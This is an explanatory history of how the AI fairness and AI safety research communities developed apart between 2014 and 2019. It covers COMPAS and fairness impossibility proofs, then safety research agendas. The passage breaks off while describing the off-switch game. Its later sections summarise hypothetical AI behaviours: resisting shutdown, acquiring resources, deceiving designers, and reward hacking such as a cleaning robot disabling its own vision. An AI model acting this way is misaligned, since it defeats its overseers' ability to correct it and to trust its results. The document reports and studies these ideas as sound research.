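# How the AI Fairness and AI Safety Communities Formed Separately, 2014–2019

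## Two research communities in the years 2014 to 2019

AI fairness and AI safety, two fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence can do, both grew into organised communities between 2014 and 2019. Fairness researchers studied systems that lenders, employers, police forces and courts already used. They asked whether those systems discriminated, whether outsiders could find out how they worked, and who was accountable for the results. Safety researchers tried to prevent accidents and loss of control as AI became more capable. The worst outcomes they considered were human extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, known as existential risks.

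Many people now call the fairness community's work "AI ethics", and most later writing about the split uses that label. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the two fields to older work in technology ethics, the social study of technology and safety engineering. It dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems into practical use. Both groups worried about AI in those years, but they rarely worked together.

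### Basic terms

Most of the AI in use in these years was built with machine learning, in which developers fit a program to examples, called training data, instead of writing the rules by hand. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, describe its methods as finding statistical correlations in data and using them to improve some measure of performance. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loans that will or won't be repaid. Its developers train it on cases already labeled with the correct category, then judge it by how accurately it labels new ones.

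Training needs a target, and the target is a formula called the objective function. For a classifier it is usually the average error over the training data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ describes case $i$, $y_i$ is its recorded label, $f$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Training adjusts $f$ until this number is as small as the method can make it.

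Much of what worried fairness researchers follows from training classifiers to minimize average error on labelled data. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a court that wants to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. The available data shows who gets arrested, not who commits crimes, and there is reason to think that arrests, especially for drugs, fall more heavily on minorities because police patrol their neighbourhoods more. The labels are therefore skewed, and a classifier that fits them well reproduces the skew. Minimizing average error can also produce worse predictions for a smaller group. For example, if most college applicants hire tutors, take the entrance exam several times and report only their best score, while a smaller group does none of this, the same score means different things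 in the two groups. If one formula can't fit both, the smallest average error comes from fitting the larger group and getting the smaller one wrong more often.

Safety researchers also worried about the objective function, but for a different reason. Francis Rhys Ward, who has worked on the safety of autonomous systems, argues in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) that nobody could write down everything people care about in such a formula. In an example Ward borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend is called alignment. Alignment matters more as systems grow more powerful, so safety researchers write a lot about artificial general intelligence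 (AGI), which would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them in nearly all of those tasks.

The fairness community's nearest equivalent to alignment is algorithmic accountability, the obligation to explain and answer for automated decisions and to remedy the harm they do. That obligation falls on people and institutions, and they can't meet it just by changing a formula. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers tend to attribute failures to a badly specified objective, while fairness researchers tend to see them as sociotechnical, involving the people, institutions and history around the program. Fairness researchers also ask whose values the objective represents.

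### What AI could do at the time

Organisations were using machine learning in serious decisions well before it could converse well. Chouldechova and Roth wrote in 2018 that it had once mainly served advertising and spam filters, but was now used to screen loan applicants, deploy police officers and inform bail and parole decisions. The best-known case was COMPAS, software that gave US judges a score for a defendant's risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS produced more false positives for African Americans than for white defendants, according to *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023). A false positive here is a person the software marks as a likely reoffender who does not reoffend.

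Other abilities were advancing quickly. Neural networks, a family of machine learning models, had benefited from larger datasets and faster computers, and by the middle of the decade they could label everyday photographs about as accurately as people on the standard test. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, years earlier than many specialists had expected. In 2019 the laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of English for several paragraphs, though it often drifted off topic or contradicted itself.

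AI systems in this period were not close to AGI. AlphaGo, for example, could only play Go. Safety researchers therefore had to argue from theory and the direction of progress about machines that did not yet exist. A fairness researcher in 2016 could point to a named product, a court and a set of records, and critics could check the calculations. Nobody in 2016 knew how fast later systems would improve.

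### The starting point in 2013

In 2013, the AI safety community had institutes but little standing among AI researchers, while fairness scholars held posts in many university departments and were barely organised.

The oldest safety institute was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 according to its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Until 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, and it ran public conferences and rationality training alongside its research. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (2013), MIRI announced that it had changed its name, handed most of its other activities to other organisations and would now concentrate on the mathematics of how to build an AI that could improve itself and still keep humane values. The reasons it gave were partly tactical. Mathematicians could take an interest in a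 clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's fears, and MIRI noted that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft within hours. Only four people attended its first research workshop, in November 2012, and twelve attended the second. MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each.

MIRI left much of the public persuasion to two university centres whose prestige it admitted it could not match: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which began in 2012. FHI was also small. Sandberg (2024), who worked there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. It held its first conference devoted to AI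 in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. MIRI included Dewey's papers among its examples of the mathematics it wanted. These researchers already formed one circle, but they lacked an audience in computer science. Sandberg writes of AI practitioners who doubted that there was any real science in AI safety.

Fairness research had several parallel lines of work. The oldest, a burst of research between 1966 and 1976 on whether tests were biased, had mostly been forgotten. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) found that this research had anticipated much of the later mathematics, including the discovery that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, but had ended without any broad technical solution. In 2008, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini at Pisa started again from data mining, the search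 for patterns in large databases. Their paper, *Discrimination aware data mining*, showed that deleting sensitive attributes such as race does not guarantee fair credit decisions, because background knowledge about other attributes can bring the discrimination back. For instance, a neighbourhood may stand in for its residents' race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) came from theoretical computer science and borrowed tools from the study of privacy. It proposed that a fair classifier must treat similar people similarly, given an agreed measure of who is similar for the task.

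Other researchers were collecting evidence. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 personal names on two websites. On the busier site, a name given mostly to Black babies was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting the person had an arrest record.

Lawyers, sociologists and media scholars had their own discussion, and in May 2013 many of them met the computer scientists at Governing Algorithms, a conference at New York University. NYU Law's report lists a computer scientist who spoke on the history of algorithms, a law professor who spoke on credit scoring, and an ethicist who had worked on a video surveillance project. Moritz Hardt (2013), in *Occupy algorithms*, a blog post about the event, counted more than a dozen fields in the room and reported spending about an hour on the meaning of "socio-technical performativity of algorithms". Hardt, who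 co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, had to tell the conference what computer science could offer, and found that there wasn't much. Hardt singled out a paper on bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had published seventeen years earlier.

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil gave a similar account in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe. She described leaving a job in 2011 to study these questions when, as far as she knew, almost nobody was paying attention to them.

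### Foundings from 2013 to 2019

By 2019 both communities had institutions. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives the founding months of most of those established between 2014 and 2017. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives the founding year of the Future of Life Institute, and Personal Democracy's page on *danah boyd* gives that of Data & Society. The FAT* website gives the date of the conference's first meeting.

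| Year | Fairness community | Safety community | Wider or mixed bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Governing Algorithms conference (May); Data & Society, a research institute in New York | MIRI takes its present name | |
| 2014 | FAT/ML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (December) | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds safety research | |
| 2015 | Algorithms and Accountability conference, New York University (February) | Puerto Rico conference on beneficial AI (January); OpenAI, a research laboratory (December) | |
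| 2016 | Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign against biased AI (November) | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (August) | Partnership on AI, an alliance of companies and nonprofits (September); Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge (October) |
| 2017 | AI Now Institute, New York (November) | FHI's Governance of AI Program | DeepMind Ethics & Society, a company research unit (October) |
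| 2018 | FAT*, the conference that grew out of FAT/ML and similar workshops (February) | | Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) |
| 2019 | Second FAT* conference, Atlanta (January) | | |

Sorting these groups into columns is a judgement. Others saw two movements, but in 2020 Belfield, writing from the Cambridge risk centre, listed FAT/ML, OpenAI, the Algorithmic Justice League and the rest together as the work of one "AI community" that wanted the technology to be safe and beneficial.

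AI safety also had no equivalent of FAT*. Dean and colleagues found in 2021 that safety researchers still met in workshops and panels at general AI conferences. The gap remained when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They could collect fairness papers by downloading the proceedings of two conferences, but for safety they had to extend an existing collection by hand with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

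### What "community" means, and the older safety engineers

A community here means a group of people who share venues, funders, co-authors and norms about what counts as good work. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community", which Belfield defines as a network of recognised experts who also share beliefs about their subject, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, apply the term only to the AI safety community. They describe how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions held it together, along with ideas from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort.

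The two groups are harder to separate by subject matter. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of AI safety: any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on biased scores used in courts would clearly qualify, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that safety researchers and organisations often don't talk as if it did.

The best measurements of the separation come from later years. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by vocabulary, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group. Yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both vocabularies, so interest in both subjects was common even though joint work was not. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers up to July 2025 and classed 95.4% of them as "disengagement". The label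 sounds harsher than it is, because a paper can be classed this way just for never mentioning the other field, which most specialist papers have no reason to mention. They classed only 32 of more than 3,500 papers as openly hostile.

Both groups are distinct from safety engineering, a much older field that deals with aircraft, cars, factories and other complex systems. According to Ward, who knew both worlds, safety engineers set requirements for a particular system, then gather evidence that the system meets them through testing, mathematical verification, expert judgement and compliance with regulation. They did this for flight-assistance technology before turning to machine learning and self-driving cars.

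The routine needs a system to examine and a clear idea of how it might fail. Researchers who worried about AGI had no such system, and instead studied the goals a very capable machine might have and forecast when one might arrive. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) notes that the safety community confined its wider social inquiry to catastrophes threatening humanity's survival, a scale of concern unusual in engineering. An aviation engineer and a MIRI mathematician could both say they worked on the safety of autonomous systems, but they would have almost no methods in common.

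## The case for studying systems already in use

Fairness researchers argued that the study of AI's dangers should begin with systems already in use, and they had plenty to examine. Lenders, employers and courts used scores that could treat groups unequally even when nobody intended it. The people being scored could seldom see or challenge the scores, and the law was badly placed to help them. Better engineering would remove some of the harm, but somebody would still have to decide what counted as fair.

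### Discrimination that nobody intended

In January 2014 President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta for a 90-day study of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large sets of records. Much of the resulting report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), concerns privacy. But Podesta's group also found that the new techniques could undercut long-standing civil rights protections in housing, credit, employment, health and education, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate.

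The examples Podesta's group gave were mostly mild. Boston had built a phone app, Street Bump, that detected potholes when the phone jolted. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to carry smartphones, so the app could have steered road repairs towards richer neighbourhoods. The city noticed in time and gave the app first to its own road inspectors, who covered every district. E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether new employees may work in the United States, had a worse record. A 2009 evaluation found that it wrongly failed at first to confirm 0.3% of citizens and 2.1% of non-citizens. The group also worried about companies that sold scores rating consumers' ability to pay or likely job security. US law lets people see and correct their credit reports, but it gave them no such rights over these newer scores.

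The group wanted the Justice Department and the main federal consumer and employment regulators to hire people who could recognise discriminatory results, and to plan how to investigate those results. It proposed no new law on discrimination, and it did not say how an official or a programmer could tell whether a particular result was discriminatory.

That gap became a research problem in December 2014, at the first FAT/ML workshop. The workshop's announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, quoted the White House report and was addressed to machine learning researchers. The organisers asked which formal definitions of fairness were meaningful, how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and whether anyone could test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. They also planned to discuss law and morals, but they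 did not ask whether an employer or a court should use a classifier at all, or what either owed to people it had already harmed.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) gave the fullest account of how unintended discrimination arises. Solon Barocas, who had trained in media studies, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer who had once designed circuits, first posted the article in August 2014 and published it in the *California Law Review* in 2016. In July 2015 they summarised the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), using the example of an employer that wants software to find good applicants.

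An employer that wants software to screen job applicants must first define a good employee in terms that a computer can measure. Reasonable people would choose different measures, which may favour different groups. The employer must then supply examples for the software to learn from. If its managers have always rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, the software will learn to do the same. The software also needs information about each applicant, and the cheap information may be too coarse. For example, a university's reputation reveals little about job skills, and members of some minorities are less likely to have attended a famous one, so the software will overlook more of the able candidates among them. More detailed information would help, but it costs money to collect.

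Even an accurate model can discriminate. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. That distance can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. Evolv stopped using it, though other companies did not. Barocas and Selbst admitted they knew of no obvious way to decide how closely a useful predictor may track race before an employer should give it up.

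Barocas and Selbst's legal argument concerns Title VII, the US civil rights law that forbids employment discrimination. A rejected applicant who can't prove intent can still sue over "disparate impact", meaning that a practice harms one group more than others. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and a business necessity, and the applicant may then point to a less discriminatory alternative. Evidence that a selection method predicts job performance strongly supports a claim of necessity. Data mining is designed to find such predictors, so Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even where the prediction works only because of past prejudice.

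Barocas and Selbst saw the harm as the exclusion of already disadvantaged groups, and thought courts and lawmakers had to deal with it because programmers often had no way to remove the prejudice from old records. They considered only American employment law, and they spent little time on deliberate discrimination because a prejudiced employer had simpler methods. They offered no ready reform, but called for a fresh look at what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a response in the same law review written as the opinion of an invented court, is slightly more optimistic about the law.

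### Who has to answer for a decision

Thirteen researchers, most of them computer scientists and including Diakopoulos and Friedler, wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* for the FAT/ML community. They tried to stop people from blaming software for harm that nobody intended, and began from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible. Their five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. In practice, a company would name a person who must fix problems, explain decisions in plain language, record sources of error, let outsiders probe the system, and check that its effects do not discriminate between groups.

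Diakopoulos and colleagues wrote for developers and product managers. They asked them to draft a social impact statement at the design stage, revise it before and after launch, and publish it when the system went live. The practical steps they recommended include comparing error rates across groups and writing terms of use that allow researchers to run automated audits. They deliberately left out privacy and the effects of experiments on people, since others had covered both, and kept some terms vague so that the principles would apply widely. The document does not require companies to follow the principles.

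The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society in computing, endorsed similar ideas in 2017. Its US policy council approved a statement early that year and reissued it jointly with its European counterpart on 25 May. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) reproduces all seven principles: awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance (a record of where training data came from), auditability, and validation and testing. The statement focused on bias against individuals and society. The councils addressed a wider audience than Diakopoulos and colleagues had, including system owners and users, and they wanted regulators to encourage ways for people to question decisions and obtain redress. They also said institutions should be responsible for the decisions of algorithms they use, even when nobody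 can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.

Under the ACM statement, builders should describe their training data and ideally open it to public scrutiny. A large exception lets them restrict access to protect privacy or trade secrets, or to stop people from gaming the system. Trade secrecy was one of the main obstacles fairness researchers faced, because the company that sold COMPAS kept its formulas secret.

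### Why a formula can't settle what is fair

Under both sets of principles, developers should test for discriminatory effects, and Diakopoulos and colleagues suggest comparing error rates. Neither set includes guidance for when two reasonable tests give conflicting results, as they did over COMPAS. ProPublica compared the people who did not reoffend and found that the software had wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, compared the people marked as high-risk and found that similar shares of each race went on to reoffend. Both calculations were right, and Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when the groups reoffend at different rates, a score that passes Northpointe's test can't also have equal error rates.

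The proof needs four quantities. The base rate, $p$, is the share of a group that reoffends. Precision, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the software flags $\text{TPR}\times pN$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, by the definition of precision. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, $(1-p)N$, gives Chouldechova's identity:

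$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

Now suppose that precision and the true positive rate are both 60% in two groups. The last two factors come to $\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times 0.6=0.4$, so the false positive rate is $0.4\times p/(1-p)$. In group A, half the people reoffend, and the rate is $0.4\times 1=40\%$. In group B a fifth do, and it is $0.4\times 0.25=10\%$. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

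| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend, missed | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| True positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the software flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

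A developer could remove that gap by cancelling three quarters of group A's flags at random. That would leave 125 flags, 75 correct and 50 wrong, so precision would stay at 60% and the false positive rate would fall to 10%. But the software would then miss 425 of group A's 500 reoffenders, and some of their future victims would probably live in the same neighbourhoods. The developer could instead make the software worse for group B until it flagged 40% of that group's non-reoffenders. Group B would then have 440 flags, only 120 of them correct, so a flagged defendant would have a 27% chance of reoffending, compared with 60% in group A. A judge who knew this would have good reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

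The choice among these depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, how bad it is to release someone who commits another crime, and whether a score should mean the same thing for everyone. No calculation can settle it, and Chouldechova accordingly calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She cites estimates that put the cost of a missed reoffender at anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm. The choice also depends on how the score is used. Suppose the longest and shortest sentences that the guidelines allow are ten months apart. If flagged defendants get the longest and everyone else gets the shortest, non-reoffenders in group A will serve three months more on average than those in group B. If a flag brings extra support instead, the same gap in flagging might benefit group A.

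Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that give a probability. They required that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same hold for people who don't reoffend. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Satisfying them approximately requires one of those two situations to hold approximately. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software, so it is no reason to prefer judges. It may even be a slight reason to prefer software, since a formula has to make explicit a choice that a judge can leave vague. Barocas made this point in the slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (2019), urging critics not to abandon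 formalisation, since it can expose the values behind a project.

The base rates are also open to doubt. In the Florida records that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Some of that difference may reflect where police patrol, which the identity doesn't account for. Finding out how much requires studying the police.

### Studying the society around the system

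Crawford and Calo (2016) proposed that wider kind of study in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a comment article in *Nature*. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, had helped organise a series of White House workshops on AI. They observed that hospitals and courts were already using these systems, and that there was no agreed method for measuring the effects on people over time.

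Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo thought the existing responses to concerns about AI's social effects were useful but inadequate. Companies complied with rules and fixed problems after complaints, which let them go on testing products on the public. Designers consulted likely users about their values, but usually assumed the system would be built and so didn't ask whether it should be. Philosophers and the press favoured thought experiments, such as whom a driverless car should hit, which left out whether the money spent on driverless cars would be better spent on public transport.

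Crawford and Calo instead proposed a "social-systems analysis", which would consider every effect of an AI system on every party, from conception through design and deployment to regulation. They applied it to software that Chicago police used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the software made police more likely to target certain people and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine the history of the police data, ask residents about it, and check whether the police used similar methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

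Their best example, which involves no prejudice, is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. Nobody could have found the mistake by checking the model's accuracy on those records, because the records contained the same mistake, so finding it required knowledge of the hospital's routine.

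Crawford and Calo had the broadest idea of harm among these writers. It included changes to the relationship between doctor and patient, and the unfairness of explaining financial decisions to rich investors but not to poor borrowers. They called on researchers in many disciplines, government departments and industry to do the work, and on governments, foundations and companies to pay for it. But they gave no procedure for analyzing all possible effects on all parties, a task that could continue indefinitely. They did not explain how to weigh one effect against another or who should have the power to stop a project.

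### Does fear of superintelligence distract from present harm?

Crawford had already addressed a wider public in June 2016, in the *New York Times* essay *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford wrote that warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and from Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction from the very real problems" of AI today. Among those problems, Google's photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas, and Nikon's cameras had mistaken Asian faces for blinking ones. Crawford explained the neglect of such problems by observing that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, who perhaps had no bigger threat to fear, while "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here."

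The *Nature* article that October opened with a similar claim that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. Crawford and Calo classed the scenario of a machine that rules or destroys humanity as a thought experiment. They mentioned one piece of safety research, a "red button" for halting a system that escapes control, but presented it as an example of corporate compliance, alongside Google's fix to its photo app. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute co-wrote the paper they cited for the button.

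Whether rich men's fears set the agenda is partly a question about power. The distraction claim is causal, since it means that present harms would have received more attention, money or research if people had talked less about superintelligence. Crawford and Calo gave no figures for this in *Nature*, but their main argument doesn't depend on it, because a biased hiring model deserves investigation regardless of how much other people discuss superintelligence.

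Safety researchers had their own case for working on future systems. They answer the distraction claim by arguing that concern about AI isn't a fixed quantity, and that someone who starts to worry about one danger may well worry more about others. A post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with safety researchers, makes this argument under the title *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) connects the two concerns more closely. It argues that the social and political damage done by existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival, in which case work on present harm also addresses existential risk.

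The dispute intensified after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The following year, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, written partly in answer to them, argues that the worse any possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Calling the subject a distraction assumes that the danger is negligible, which is the matter in dispute.

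By then, the claim could be checked against evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into premises, including that politicians concentrate on future AI, that talk of existential risk caused this, and that present harms suffer as a result. It finds the claim largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems had held steady or even grown alongside talk of extinction. It also acknowledges that the two concerns can favour different measures. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may think would achieve nothing.

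For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated various harms. In the third study, they rated whether AI could cause each harm, how likely it was within ten years, and how serious it would be.

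The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study, they also raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas those ratings should have fallen if fear of extinction were a distraction. The only result that favours the distraction claim comes from the second study, where participants who saw the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more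 likely to do so.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the result doesn't show much more than that. Crawford's complaint in 2016 was about money and conferences, and Crawford and Calo's was about researchers. Experiments on online volunteers in 2024 provide little evidence about either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Grant records and hiring decisions from 2014 to 2019 would be better evidence for Crawford and Calo's claim.

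## The case for preparing for more capable systems

Safety researchers wanted people to start preparing for dangerous AI before anyone could build it. Their argument has four premises. AI may exceed people at most kinds of thinking. A very capable system will pursue the objective its designers wrote down, even where they meant something else. The designers may find the system hard to correct once it is running. The research that could prevent these problems may take decades, so it has to start early.

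### The argument, premise by premise

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave the fullest version of this case. MIRI released it as its technical agenda in December 2014, the month of the first FAT/ML workshop. The paper spent little time on the first premise, that progress in AI would, barring catastrophe, one day produce machines that match or exceed human intelligence, and it gave no date. It also cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion".

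*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) first appeared in 2015, after that January's Puerto Rico conference, and more than 8,000 people signed the open letter that went with it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued for preparing while claiming only that the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks was not negligible. They acknowledged that a panel of AI specialists in 2008–09 had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion, though the panel still wanted more research on how complex systems might behave.

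The second premise had some small-scale evidence. Soares and Fallenstein described a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is to collect as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and collect it again.

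Soares and Fallenstein thought that making a machine more intelligent wouldn't be enough to make it do what its designers wanted. It might understand their intentions but have no reason to act on them, just as people understand that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and use contraceptives anyway. Teaching the machine by example is also risky. If the training examples label happy people as good, it may learn to value anything that looks like a happy person, including a mechanical doll. Barocas and Selbst had found much the same difficulty in defining a good employee for hiring software.

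As for the third premise, programmers in 2014 could correct a faulty system by shutting it down and editing its code. But a more capable system would have the same reason to resist shutdown as Russell's coffee-fetching robot. It would also have a reason to acquire resources, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to design "corrigible" systems, which would let people correct them even when they could prevent it. Penalising deception might fail, because a clever system could mislead people in ways its designers' definition did not cover. Stuart Armstrong had a partial solution to the smaller problem of making a machine shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to guard it.

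This premise applies to systems that plan ahead to reach a goal. A program that scores loan applicants does not plan ahead, so shutting it down would not interrupt a plan.

The fourth premise is that some of the research has to be done before the systems exist. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal method, tracing every possible sequence of moves. No computer can finish that calculation, but it defines what programmers' shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar theory of general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system. They conceded that engineers often build first and develop the theory later, but thought this too dangerous when mistakes could cost lives. They expected early superhuman systems to do some of the research, but not the research on corrigibility.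 They reasoned that if a system had reasons to deceive people, nobody could trust it to remove those reasons.

### The same problems in a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley relied little on the first premise. They thought that talk of superintelligence could become "unnecessarily speculative", so they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

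| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | The objective covers cleaning and ignores everything else |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | The objective has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers | People can't check every decision |
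| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things |
| Distributional shift | Use its office methods on a factory floor | The workplace differs from the one it trained in |

None of these problems has an easy fix. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Penalising every change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing it. A better rule might compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box.

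The main advantage of these ideas over MIRI's agenda was that researchers could test them immediately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated environments. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. These failures were expected, because neither algorithm had any way to detect the difference. The results show that the second premise holds for ordinary learning methods in a simulation built to expose the failure, but not how often real products would fail in this way.

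### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looked for a way around the third premise. In the game, a robot can act immediately without consulting a human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

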